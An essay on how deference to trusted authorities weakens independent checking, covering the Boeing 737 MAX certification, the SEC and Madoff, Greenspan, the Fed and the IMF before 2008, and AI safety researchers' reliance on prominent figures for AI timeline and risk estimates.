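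The dispute is about the accuracy of individuals, but a safety panel also cares about the accuracy of the group. Suppose nine reviewers each estimate a failure rate, and their private estimates have independent errors with a variance of 1. They then hear an equally precise public estimate, with r again at three quarters. The variance of each reviewer's error falls from 1 to 0.68, as Svensson would expect. But the variance of the error in the panel's average rises from 0.11 to 0.64, because all nine now share the public estimate's error. The panel's variance would still rise to 0.28 if the reviewers had no wish to agree and weighted the two sources correctly. The nine reviewers who copied a leader half the time also became more accurate individually and less accurate as a panel.

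### Why a small check can seem pointless

The order of evidence also affects how much people check. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023), in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, asked people in Guatemala and the United States to guess whether a jar was red or blue. A red jar held 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, and a blue jar held the reverse. Participants saw four balls drawn for free and could pay for up to five more draws.

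Someone who has seen three red balls and one blue should think the jar is 69% likely to be red. One more draw can't change her guess, and two more can at best produce a tie, so she should buy at least three draws or none. Participants in this position chose to buy in only 34.5% of decisions. Other participants had seen two red balls and knew that two more free draws would come later. They should have been equally confident, but a single purchased draw could change their guess when combined with the free draws, and they chose to buy in 53.5% of decisions. When the same people faced both situations, the figures were 31.3% and 40.8%.

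So free information doesn't always discourage checking. It did when participants were evenly undecided and knew more was coming. When they already leaned one way, the promise of more information encouraged them to look for themselves, but their guesses were no more accurate.

A verdict from a trusted authority might stop people checking because the tests they have time to run could not change their minds. Suppose a reviewer can run tests that are each right 70% of the time, and she has just heard a verdict from an authority she believes is right 80% of the time. One test contradicting the authority would not change her mind, but two would. If the authority's fame leads her to believe it is right 95% of the time, she would need four contrary tests, so she has no reason to run any if she only has time for three.

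An inflated reputation thus makes people check less even if they are perfectly logical. This follows if we assume the reviewer cares only about her own yes-or-no answer. Her single contrary test would still be useful to colleagues with contrary results of their own, but they can't see it if she never runs it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on one another by agreement. The authority in the manufacturer's home country certifies an aircraft's design, and authorities elsewhere validate the certificate by closely checking selected points. Boeing's home authority is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose certificates had long carried great weight abroad.

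The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died. A joint review team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as a complete and integrated function. The team found that the FAA had been too little involved, and knew too little about how MCAS worked, to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing staff, so foreign regulators who relied on the FAA were also relying on Boeing.

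Foreign regulators kept relying on the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash. The aircraft continued to fly worldwide, and the FAA's main response was a directive about what pilots should do. Foreign regulators stopped relying on the certification after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union's safety agency grounded it the day after, both before the FAA.

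The European agency then told the European Parliament that it would not delegate approval of Boeing's design changes to the FAA and would conduct its own broader review of the design. European and Canadian pilots flew their own tests. The European and Canadian authorities both attached conditions that the FAA had not, including a procedure for silencing a distracting false stall warning. The European agency cleared the aircraft in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, and said that it would examine future American designs more closely.

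In this case, foreign regulators did less checking of their own because they trusted the FAA's, which fits the premise. But they did so under formal agreements and in an industry with an excellent safety record, not out of awe for the FAA. It is also unclear whether a fuller foreign review in 2017 would have caught the fault, since the reviewers would have started from the same fragmentary documents and, unlike later reviewers, would not have known where to look.

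### Bernard Madoff and the SEC

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, paid his existing investors with money from new ones until he confessed in December 2008. By then, the SEC had conducted three examinations and two investigations related to his business. Its Inspector General, an internal watchdog, published a report in 2009 on the agency's failure to uncover the fraud.

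The Inspector General found no evidence that anyone working on these inquiries had a financial or other improper connection to Madoff that influenced the work, or that senior officials had interfered. He also did not find that a romance between an SEC official and Madoff's niece had affected the examinations.

He did find that the SEC received six substantial complaints between 1992 and 2008 and never investigated them thoroughly and competently. He blamed this mainly on inexperienced staff, poor planning, too narrow a focus and a failure to verify what Madoff told them. In 1992, for example, examiners wanted records from the central depository that holds securities for brokers, but they got them from Madoff instead. Simply asking an outside party could have shown that Madoff was not trading on the scale he claimed.

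The evidence about Madoff's standing in the Inspector General's report comes mostly from interviews. Examiners recalled a captivating storyteller who knew a great deal about the industry, and one member of the enforcement staff acknowledged a bias in favour of people who seem reputable. This is evidence that his reputation impressed some of the people checking him. But the Inspector General did not present it as the main cause of the failure to catch him. The report also has no comparison with how the same staff treated obscure firms, and inexperienced examiners might have failed to call the depository about any firm.

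The report's findings about investors support the premise better. Some who had doubts about Madoff took comfort that the SEC had examined him and found no fraud, and Madoff himself brought up the examinations to reassure them. Investors treated the SEC's failure to find fraud as a finding that there was none, and some gave him money as a result.

### What reliance saves

Checking takes time that reviewers could spend elsewhere. Suppose a full review finds 80% of the serious flaws in a product, and a trusted foreign authority has already done one. A second, equally good and independent review would find 80% of the remaining 20%, or 16 of every 100 flaws. The same effort on an equally risky product that nobody has reviewed would find 80. Even if the foreign authority had found only 40% of the flaws, a second review would find 48. A regulator with too few reviewers should therefore look at the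 unreviewed product first. Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues make a related point about markets, where less private checking is not in itself a loss if the public signal makes up for it.

Two things can cancel this advantage. The regulator's budget may be cut because somebody else is checking, so the time it saves doesn't go to additional reviews. The first review may also be much less thorough than it looks. If the foreign authority merely accepted the manufacturer's word, a second review is really the first, and is worth as much as a review of a new product.

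A regulator that relies on another authority's review can check how thorough it was with modest effort, by asking to see the authority's work on one important system. This is much quicker than waiting for the authority to miss a rare flaw. In 2017 a foreign regulator could have asked for the FAA's own assessment of what would happen if the sensor feeding MCAS failed. It could have noticed how little the FAA had independently examined without finding the fault itself.

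## Central bankers before the 2008 crisis

Alan Greenspan chaired the US Federal Reserve from 1987 to January 2006. People chose to rely on him because they thought he was extraordinarily good at his job, whereas the aviation regulators who relied on the FAA had signed agreements to do so. The years before the financial crisis are therefore a better test of whether admiration weakens oversight. The results are harder to interpret, though, because almost everybody missed the danger, including people who didn't admire him.

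### Greenspan's standing in 2005

In August 2005 the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City devoted its annual conference at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to Greenspan's record. In the main assessment, *Understanding the Greenspan Standard*, Blinder and Reis (2005) concluded that he had "a legitimate claim to being the greatest central banker who ever lived". They joked that financial markets considered him about as infallible as the Chinese had once considered Chairman Mao.

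Alan Blinder, Greenspan's former vice-chairman, had left the Fed in frustration at the way Greenspan monopolised power, according to The American Interest's *The Amazing Bubble Man* (2005). Some of the audience wondered whether he would take his revenge. But Kahn (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, a summary for the conference's hosts, wrote that the participants were "universal in their praise". Praise is expected at a retirement event, but Greenspan was admired well beyond this one. According to the Washington Examiner's *Greenspan denies blame for crisis, admits ‘flaw’*, most members of Congress had held him in "respect bordering on awe". Fed-watchers used to look at how full his briefcase was for a hint about interest rates, Wiseman and Rugaber (2026) wrote in *Former Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan dies at 100*.

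Greenspan had earned much of this trust. In the late 1990s US unemployment fell from 5.4% to 4%, a level at which most economists expected inflation to rise sharply. His colleagues were eager to raise interest rates. He thought that workers' productivity was growing faster than people realised, which would hold prices down, and he kept rates roughly steady. Inflation stayed low. Blinder and Reis think this may go down as his greatest achievement, though they add that nobody can tell from essentially one observation whether it was genius or luck. Either way, if the committee had followed its own judgment, it would probably have put people out of work for no reason.

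His admirers then extended their trust to other subjects. Blinder and Reis complained that he had become the country's unofficial wise man on taxes, pensions, trade and education. For safety, it mattered that admirers trusted his judgment on the soundness of banks as well as on interest rates. Even well-informed critics like Blinder and Reis could be relaxed about bank soundness. In the same paper, they filled in an imaginary table for the spring of 2005 to illustrate how a central bank might track risks. They rated banking risk and credit risk as low and stable, and the management of both as strong.

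### How Rajan's warning went down

Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the IMF, spoke at the same conference. In *Raghuram Rajan — Debt, Monetary Policy, and Unintended Consequences*, he told the podcaster Joseph Walker that he had planned to describe the good things that had happened in finance under Greenspan but became worried as he wrote. He couldn't see where all the risk had gone.

Rajan's 2005 paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, argued that economies might be more exposed than in the past to turmoil starting in the financial sector, because of how financial firms paid their managers. A fund that insures other people against a disaster expected once in 20 years will report steady profits in about 19 of them. Its manager collects a bonus in each of those years and keeps the bonuses when the disaster comes. If many funds do this at once, they fail together.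 Rajan suggested changing managers' incentives so that they would take less of this risk.

Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave one of the two formal replies, *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). He began by saying that eighteen years of observing Greenspan had very much influenced his view of Rajan's paper. He then set out what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", which holds that firms' efforts to protect themselves from one another's failures generally work well and that government regulation can weaken them. Kohn was openly judging a warning by the beliefs of a colleague he admired.

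But Kohn also gave reasons. Lending had continued between 2001 and 2003 even though share prices had collapsed and many companies had defaulted. Market prices had not clearly become more volatile. Japan, which had kept the old-fashioned system that Rajan thought safer, had the worst banking trouble of any rich country. The big institutions that employed fund managers had reputations to lose, so they could be expected to stop managers from chasing short-term gains. Anyone in the room could have checked these arguments. The last one was the weak point, since Rajan's case was that employers were failing to do this.

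By Kahn's account, the participants disagreed about whether markets had become riskier and whether they needed new rules. Rajan remembers a mixture of anger and resignation. When he went to greet Greenspan afterwards, he found him "obviously not pleased", and two people from private firms were telling Greenspan that he had to stop them from taking these risks. Walker recalls that Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, attacked the paper's premise as "slightly Luddite".

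Rajan, who later ran India's central bank, is fairly generous to his critics, saying that warnings of a crisis are "a dime a dozen". At any moment perhaps fifteen people are predicting disaster, and one of them will nearly always be right. A regulator who couldn't tell them apart would give each about a 7% chance. This is a fair defence of ignoring a vague warning, but Rajan's warning named a mechanism regulators could have investigated, for instance by asking how large banks paid their traders and how much of the risk they were selling ended up back with them.

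He was also head of research at the IMF, which was responsible for warning governments. He explained his dissent to the people who most needed to hear it, but it changed very little, and the IMF still gave no clear warning in the two years that followed.

Greenspan's own warnings had no more effect than Rajan's. He told the same conference that investors had grown complacent, and that history "has not dealt kindly" with the aftermath of long periods in which they ask for little reward for taking risks. He had given similar warnings since 1996, when he suggested that share prices reflected "irrational exuberance". Blinder and Reis note that this remark disturbed the stock market only briefly, and that he repeated it several times without effect. Investors studied even his briefcase for clues about interest rates, but they mostly ignored his warnings that they were paying too much.

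### What Greenspan conceded in 2008

On 23 October 2008, five weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Greenspan testified to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, which published the transcript in *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators* (2010). Its chairman, Henry Waxman, read out Greenspan's past statements against regulating derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset) and asked whether he had been wrong. Greenspan answered, "Partially." He said he had relied on lenders' self-interest to protect their shareholders and was in "shocked disbelief" that it had not. He also said he had found "a flaw in the model" by which he understood the world, after 40 years of considerable evidence that it worked exceptionally well.

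Greenspan also explained why so many firms went wrong together. The risk models that banks used had generally covered only the previous two decades, which were good times. US house prices had never fallen far across the whole country at once in that period, so a model fitted to it would give such a fall almost no chance. Banks that used the same twenty years of data would make the same mistake, even if they had never heard of each other or of Greenspan.

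Representative Carolyn Maloney had tried to bring energy derivatives under regulation in 2000, and Greenspan wrote to the Senate in 2002 against a similar effort. At the hearing, she told him that she sincerely believed these measures would have passed without his opposition. This is a rare claim by a participant that his word decided a question of regulation, though it is one legislator's opinion about her own amendment, and other powerful people were also opposed.

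Congress was much less willing to follow Greenspan when he asked for more regulation. In 2004 he urged it to limit the growth of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that bought and guaranteed mortgages. The House passed a bill in 2005 to give them a stronger regulator, but the Senate never voted on it. One member of Waxman's committee said the two companies had spent $178 million on lobbying in ten years. Awe of Greenspan alone doesn't explain why lawmakers followed his advice in one case but not the other. They seem to have followed it when it matched what they or their donors already wanted.

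Greenspan had also relied on other people's silence. Edward Gramlich, a fellow governor, had told him about abuses in subprime lending, the business of giving mortgages to people with poor credit. Greenspan expected the board's subcommittee on consumer affairs to recommend action if the problem was serious. When it didn't, he presumed that its members saw no need for action. If they had held back because they knew his views on regulation, each side was treating the other's silence as evidence, but the hearing didn't establish whether that happened.

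He was modest about forecasting. He told the committee that forecasters in general are "doing exceptionally well" if they are right 60% of the time, though the figure was off the cuff.

### The IMF and the countries it admired

The strongest direct evidence that reputation affected overseers is that IMF staff were in awe of rich countries' officials. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office attributed this to the officials' better access to data about their banks and to the large numbers of highly qualified economists at their central banks. The staff's deference was therefore partly sensible, because an IMF team that visits a country for a couple of weeks should expect the central bank to know more about the country's banks than the team does.

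Several senior staff members told the evaluators that expressing strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career". Staff also saw that nobody was penalized for an assessment that agreed with the prevailing view and turned out to be wrong. These are the incentives in Scharfstein and Stein's model of reputational herding. Some staff believed that if they clashed with a large country's government, the fund's management would side with the government.

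Staff ignored or misread plenty of available data that pointed to trouble, such as the growth of credit and household debt, and the evaluators did not see missing data as the core problem. Teams covering rich countries typically received the information they asked for. In April 2008 the fund published an estimate of the financial sector's losses without gaining access to additional data. It had also praised some countries' financial systems before the crisis despite lacking data.

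The International Monetary Fund's own report on global financial stability had set out some of the risks, but almost half of the staff in the departments that dealt with individual countries said they seldom or never used it. That failure has more to do with divisions between departments than with awe of authority.

In the evaluation, teams also seemed more comfortable giving hard-hitting analysis to smaller rich countries and to emerging markets than to large rich ones. The teams belonged to the same organisation and had the same training and similar models, but they were franker with officials who had less standing.

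The countries with the most admired central banks are also the fund's largest shareholders. One staff member explained that "you're owned by these governments". Awe of the authorities and fear of the shareholders would both make staff gentler with the United States than with a small country, but only staff who were afraid would be keeping doubts to themselves. The evaluators found some of both. They reported that staff essentially agreed with the American and British authorities that the two countries' financial systems were sound. But someone who had worked on another large country said it was hard to deliver difficult messages "even if the team had the analysis", because the final meetings were really negotiations over wording.

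The IMF's failure to warn of the danger in the United States is the clearest case for an explanation other than overt pressure. Staff and management said that American officials had put no overt pressure on them to change their message, whereas some other large rich countries had been heavy-handed. Staff may have censored themselves without being asked, which the evaluators thought was a significant factor generally, or they may not have seen the danger.

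Japan would make a useful test because it was the IMF's second-largest shareholder, but its bank regulators had lost much of their reputation in the 1990s. If the IMF was franker with Japan than with Britain, awe of the authorities mattered as well as ownership. Iceland fits neither explanation well. It was a tiny country with almost no stake in the IMF and no celebrated central banker, yet in 2007 the IMF called its medium-term prospects "enviable". Its three largest banks collapsed the next year. A shared belief that rich countries with open markets didn't have banking crises explains the IMF's optimism better than awe or ownership does.

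IMF staff disputed much of the evaluation in a reply published with the report. They said that they had arguably considered contrarian views, but had judged wrongly when weighing them against the much larger body of mainstream evidence. They had mentioned many weaknesses in the American and British economies but had misjudged how much these mattered. They added that the vast majority of financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had also failed to see the crisis coming. The few people the evaluators praised for their foresight were mostly economists with doctorates from American and British universities, like the staff.

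This is a good reply to the charge of groupthink, since groupthink at the IMF should affect only its own staff. It is a weaker reply to the evidence about careers, which concerns what people did with their doubts. That evidence is limited because the evaluators gathered it through interviews and surveys after the crisis, when it was more comfortable to remember having been afraid to speak than having been wrong. They also acknowledged that they used subjective judgment to weigh the causes.

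### Why the Federal Reserve missed it

The Federal Reserve had some 500 economists and 2,500 staff supervising banks, so deference to outside experts can't explain what it missed. Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015), in *What Were They Thinking?*, counted how often members of its interest-rate committee mentioned various topics in meeting transcripts. Words about inflation usually came up hundreds of times in a meeting, but before 2007 subprime mortgages and the new securities built on them hardly came up.

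The committee knew about the risks. At its special discussion of housing in June 2005, a staff economist said houses might be overvalued by as much as 20%. The president of the Atlanta Fed reported that his bank supervisors saw "an accident waiting to happen". Governor Susan Bies worried that lenders had little reason to be careful because they were selling their risky loans on. Others disagreed, and one suggested houses might be too cheap. By the end, several members said they found the presentations reassuring.

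Golub and colleagues tested four explanations for this calm.

The simplest explanation is money. They found no evidence that officials had favoured banks for personal gain, though they concede that public documents were unlikely to contain any. Many academics and others with less at stake made the same mistake, which is a reason to doubt that bribes or job offers were the main cause. Cultural capture, in Kwak's sense, is much harder to rule out.

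Golub and colleagues think the Fed's committee believed that the central bank should concentrate on inflation, that investors' self-interest was better than regulation at preventing excessive risk, and that the Fed could clean up after a bubble burst. Waxman preferred a broader explanation, free-market ideology, and Greenspan did say that he had an ideology. But Greenspan also warned in 2005 that the failure of one large derivatives dealer could spread losses to others, and the committee debated at length whether houses were in a bubble, which its members would have had no reason to do if they believed that markets were always right.

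The belief that central banks could clean up after a bubble burst probably did the most damage, because it made the other mistakes seem tolerable. There was also evidence for it. When the bubble in technology shares burst in 2000, investors lost some $8 trillion, yet the recession was tiny and no sizable bank failed. Blinder and Reis argued that a strategy that had worked after the biggest bubble in history should work after others, which would presumably be smaller.

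Size was the wrong thing to compare, though. A footnote in their paper records that at the peak of the boom, loans to buy shares came to about 3% of the value of the shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Most people who lost money on shares simply became poorer. Houses are different because people buy them with borrowed money, and the lenders had also borrowed heavily. A bank that funds $100 of assets with $96 of debt is insolvent once those assets lose more than 4% of their value. Its lenders then have reason to withdraw their money, and it must sell assets, which lowers their price for every other bank. The technology crash hadn't tested whether the Fed could clean up after a banking crisis of that kind.

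Greenspan's departure in January 2006 provides an unusually good test of whether others held this belief out of deference to him. If his dominance had kept the subject off the agenda, attention should have risen under his successor, Ben Bernanke, who had a more inclusive style. Golub and colleagues found no greater discussion of mortgage finance until the trouble began in 2007. In 1999, when Bernanke was still a professor at Princeton, he and the economist Mark Gertler had also published a case against using interest rates to fight bubbles. Their argument agreed with Greenspan's view, and it comes close to a written record of an opinion formed independently.

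The test is imperfect because one year may be too short for a committee to lose its habits. The outsiders who entered scientific fields after a star's death did so over several years. A president who wanted continuity was also likely to choose a chairman who agreed with Greenspan.

Shared economic models explain more of the blind spot. In the Fed's main model, house prices affected the economy mostly by making people feel richer or poorer, and so spend more or less. The model could not represent a chain of bank failures. In December 2006 Bernanke took comfort that the troubled part of the economy was only about 15% of the whole. On that reasoning, a 10% fall in the troubled part would directly shrink the economy by 1.5%, which is bad but bearable. In September 2007, with markets already seizing up, the Fed's research director told the committee that much of what had happened "doesn't even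 directly feed into our models".

The sociologists Fligstein, Stuart Brundage and Schultz also studied the committee's transcripts and reached a similar conclusion in *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017). They argue that members made sense of events mainly through macroeconomic theory, which did not show them how foreclosures, the securities that contained the mortgages, and the wider economy were connected. Members therefore treated each piece of bad news as a separate, manageable problem. This explains how the committee could miss the danger even though it had most of the relevant information.

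Golub and colleagues found that committee members rarely cited academic theory. In the transcripts from 1996 to 2007, nobody mentioned the efficient-market hypothesis, which many critics blame for the crisis. The models reached the committee mainly through the staff's forecast, a document so influential that one former governor jokingly called it the thirteenth member of the committee. More than 60% of members' references to it between 2005 and 2007 were supportive. If deference mattered inside the Fed, members may have deferred to this forecast, which few outsiders had heard of, as much as to the chairman.

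The Fed's routines also kept people who might have objected out of Federal Open Market Committee meetings. Its bank supervisors, who were closest to the evidence about lending, attended only a handful of these meetings between 1996 and 2007.

### One rule for every bank

Jeffrey Friedman, a political theorist who edited the journal *Critical Review*, argued that regulation spread the mistake. Banks must fund part of their assets with their shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders take the first losses. Under a rule that American regulators adopted in 2001, a bank needed at least $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home mortgages it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of securities made from mortgages that a rating agency had graded AA or AAA. The rule rewarded every bank for swapping loans for highly rated securities. In Friedman's view, banks left to themselves would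 have acted on different theories about what was safe, so some would have been wrong and others right, but a regulator's theory applies to all of them and would make them all wrong if it were mistaken.

The banks are then like the nine reviewers who copied one leader. As a made-up example, if ten banks each err 30% of the time, independently of one another, all ten err together in about one case in 170,000. If a regulator who errs only 10% of the time chooses for all of them, they all err together in one case in ten.

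This can happen without anyone admiring the regulator, because banks follow the rule for profit. The deference came earlier, when regulators wrote the rating agencies' verdicts into the rule instead of judging the securities themselves. The SEC also deferred to others' standards when it began supervising the big investment banks in 2004. Christopher Cox, its chairman during the crisis, told Waxman's committee that the programme had relied on the international standards for commercial banks and on the Fed's threshold for a well-capitalised bank. He said that, with hindsight, he would have questioned both because they had proved insufficient for commercial banks as well.

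The main objection is that banks left alone don't make independent mistakes. Long-Term Capital Management, a lightly regulated hedge fund, nearly collapsed in 1998 after borrowing enormous sums. More than fifteen institutions in several countries had very large dealings with it, and none had grasped how exposed the fund was. Greenspan told colleagues that he found the list of institutions "mind boggling". No capital rule had made them trust the fund, whose partners included two Nobel laureates. If private firms herd on their own, the figure of one in 170,000 would be wrong even without the rule.

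The rule also set only a minimum. A sceptical bank could hold more capital or avoid the securities, and some banks did much better than others. AIG, an insurance company outside the banking rules, sold so much protection against mortgage losses that the government had to rescue it. So although Friedman's mechanism was real, it can't have been necessary for the shared error.

Greenspan's circle had noticed part of the problem. In his reply to Rajan, Kohn said one possible advantage of having several regulators for the same function was that they would be less likely to conform. He worried that conformity would hold back innovation, not that everyone might underestimate the same risk.

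### The inflation of 2021

The Fed made another widely shared mistake in 2021, under a chairman without Greenspan's mystique. In March, its policymakers' median forecast was that prices would rise 2.4% that year, but they rose by more than 5%. The Fed at first called the rise transitory and did not raise interest rates until March 2022. Annual consumer price inflation peaked at 9.1% that June.

At Jackson Hole in August 2024, Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, looked back on the view that the inflation of 2021 would be temporary. "The good ship Transitory was a crowded one," he said, with most mainstream analysts and rich countries' central bankers aboard. He described it as standard thinking that a central bank can wait out a temporary shortage that pushes up prices, as long as people still expect low inflation in the long run. Raising interest rates would do little to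 unblock a port, and the shortage might be over by the time higher rates slowed the economy.

This supports the view that a shared theory is enough to produce a shared error. The error did not require awe of Powell, and some of the most famous economists in the world disagreed with him. Summers warned in February 2021 that the government's spending plans could set off inflation, as did Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF. Their records on the 2008 crisis gave people no particular reason to choose them as authorities. Summers had dismissed Rajan's paper, and Blanchard wrote in 2009 that until recently he had thought financial intermediation relatively unimportant for economic fluctuations.

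It is less clear how large a mistake the Fed made in 2021, when it called inflation "transitory". Inflation later fell a long way without a recession, and much of the original rise did come from shortages and energy prices, so the standard theory was wrong mainly about how long these would last. The Fed also found its error quickly, because official inflation figures appear every month, and Powell dropped the word within about nine months. Before 2008, no similarly regular figures measured the risk that banks would fail together, so errors could grow for years.

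### How much deference explains

The case for blaming deference to Greenspan is weakest at the Federal Reserve. Bernanke held the crucial belief independently, the staff's model left out the crucial mechanism, and little changed when Greenspan left. If he had retired in 2001, his successor would probably have taken the same view of bubbles, and the same recent evidence would have supported it.

Greenspan's standing made more of a difference outside the Fed. It gave weight to the case against regulating derivatives, and it gave Kohn a ready-made framework for answering Rajan. But in both cases people had other reasons to reach the same conclusion, and Congress's treatment of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac suggests that it could ignore him when it wanted to. His reputation probably made a mistaken view more respectable and harder to challenge, but it is unlikely to be the reason the view was popular.

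The evidence from the IMF is better, because its staff described their own awe of the authorities and the fund treated weaker countries differently. But the IMF also depended on powerful shareholders, and no one has separated the effect of that dependence from the effect of awe. The staff also shared the authorities' theory of finance, so a braver IMF might have warned about the wrong thing. Before the crisis, its main concern was that the United States was borrowing too much from abroad and that the dollar might fall abruptly, which did not happen.

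Deference probably explains little of why so many experts were wrong about the banks, but more of why the few who were right had so little effect. Even this estimate comes from studying a failure. Following Greenspan had served the country well in the 1990s, and a study of his successes would also have found plenty of deference.

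## Deference to prominent figures among AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could go badly wrong, are unusual in publicly debating whom they defer to and whether they should. Much of this debate takes place on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. It is mostly about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction, and how soon AI will be able to transform the world. Researchers call their estimates of how soon this will happen their "timelines". A newcomer who wants an estimate can work through the arguments, which may take years, or adopt a prominent person's.

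Choosing whose AI forecast to adopt takes judgment. Someone who follows professional forecasters is giving weight to a record of accuracy, while someone who follows company leaders is giving weight to inside information. A person who thinks all of them are cleverer and better informed than she is might as well choose at random. Hardly anybody recommends the other extreme of ignoring every existing forecast and learning the subject from scratch. A sensible middle course is to learn why the experts believe what they do, because someone who has only copied a date, such as 2040, can't tell whether this year's AI models are a reason to change it.

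### Independent impressions and double counting

Participants in this debate distinguish a person's independent impression from her all-things-considered view, which also takes into account the fact that other people hold the views they do. Other people's arguments can shape her independent impression if she has weighed them. The usual advice is to act on the all-things-considered view, which is probably more accurate, but to tell other people the independent impression. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the term to a 2008 suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and did more than almost anyone to spread concern about AI.

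An example shows why it matters which of the two estimates people report. Dora, Emil and Fay start out thinking AI is as likely as not to transform the world within ten years. Dora finds evidence that triples the odds in favour. Emil finds unrelated evidence that halves them. Fay finds nothing. Emil and Fay then hear Dora's estimate, trust it, and triple their own odds.

| | Own evidence | Independent impression | All-things-considered view |
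|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Triples the odds | 75% | 75% |
| Emil | Halves the odds | 33% | 60% |
| Fay | None | 50% | 75% |

Suppose a newcomer also starts at even odds and multiplies the three people's odds together, treating their reports as independent evidence. If they report independent impressions, she gets 3 × ½ × 1, or 1.5 to 1. That is 60%, the right answer given all the evidence. If they report all-things-considered views, she gets 3 × 1.5 × 3, or 13.5 to 1, which is 93%, because she has counted Dora's evidence three times. Emil, the only one with evidence against, appears to be a mild supporter. Seven more people like Fay would raise the odds to about 30,000 to 1 without adding any evidence.

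In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke guessed that few of the people who quoted an AI timeline had formed an independent impression. He suspected that everyone was updating on everyone else, when all the knowledge might come from the same ten or so people. He advised people to name whoever they were deferring to.

The two kinds of opinion are hard to keep apart, so the distinction reduces double counting but doesn't eliminate it. If Fay reads Dora's argument and finds it convincing, she can honestly report 75% as her independent impression, and the newcomer will still count Dora twice. One of Clarke's readers added that people who think they are weighing technical reasons are often just trusting the speaker, who may have left out the counterarguments.

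### Whom researchers say they follow

In October 2022 Clarke asked readers of the two forums to name the three people or sources they deferred to most on timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports the 91 responses. The two most common answers were "myself", meaning the respondent's independent impression, and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report estimating when AI would arrive by comparing computers with biological brains. Both came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Yudkowsky, Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky were the next most common answers.

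These people's views vary less than the number of names suggests. Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. A respondent who listed all three might think she had consulted three independent sources when she had consulted little more than one.

Anyone could answer the survey, so it may not represent the forums' readers, let alone researchers. Clarke suspected that people with views of their own were more eager to take part, "because it's cool to say you have inside views", and that some of the less popular authorities were themselves deferring to the popular ones. Either effect would mean there was more deference than the survey shows. The survey is reasonable evidence that deference on timelines was concentrated, but not that it was concentrated on one person.

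Followers may also copy a more definite view than the authority holds. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, became known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, though his median estimate when it appeared was 2028. In the discussion of Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, one set of figures drawn from a later Kokotajlo forecast gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. Someone who learns from him only that transformative AI will arrive in 2027 is more confident than he is. Ord, a philosopher, recommends that people plan for a similarly broad range of dates. It then matters less which expert they trust, because the experts' ranges overlap much more than their headline dates do.

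For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Four thought that many people in the field did not think enough for themselves and deferred too readily to a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Alex Turner, one of the four, complained of "hero worship". Jamie Bernardi pointed out that the field now had a major influence on AI policy, so the judgment of those few mattered more.

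McLean counted only people who raised the subject, so four out of 17 doesn't mean that the other 13 disagreed. He also chose interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody from MIRI was available.

When McLean asked people for their own views and told them not to defer, their answers varied widely. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be broadly like existing language models, while four expected something quite different. Seven more or less accepted the standard story in which a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend) takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might infer. This could be because people publicly state the views they reach after weighing others' opinions and keep their disagreements private, although choosing interviewees for diversity would produce the same result.

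### The argument over Yudkowsky's risk estimates

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay, usually called "Death with Dignity", whose message was that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Two months later Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, replied with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject. He mostly left the arguments about AI alone and looked at Yudkowsky's earlier predictions:

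- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and human extinction as the default result.
- In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a small team with little computing power to write a program that would improve itself and abruptly transform the world. AI progress has since depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.
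- By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, on arguments that Garfinkel thought still had important gaps.

Garfinkel called these examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller account would look better. After a long discussion, he also conceded that his main claim was "importantly under-supported". He had not explained why the bad predictions should cancel out Yudkowsky's long experience and his part in inventing the arguments.

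He maintained that people were deferring. He argued that "Death with Dignity" contained no significant new arguments, and he could not imagine it having nearly as much effect under another name. This hypothetical comparison is the closest the debate comes to the experiment that put a Nobel laureate's name on a manuscript, though nobody published the essay under an unknown name. He also denied that the person who first develops an idea is the best judge of whether it is true. That person may be attached to the idea, and may have been early only because he was willing to accept it before the evidence supported it.

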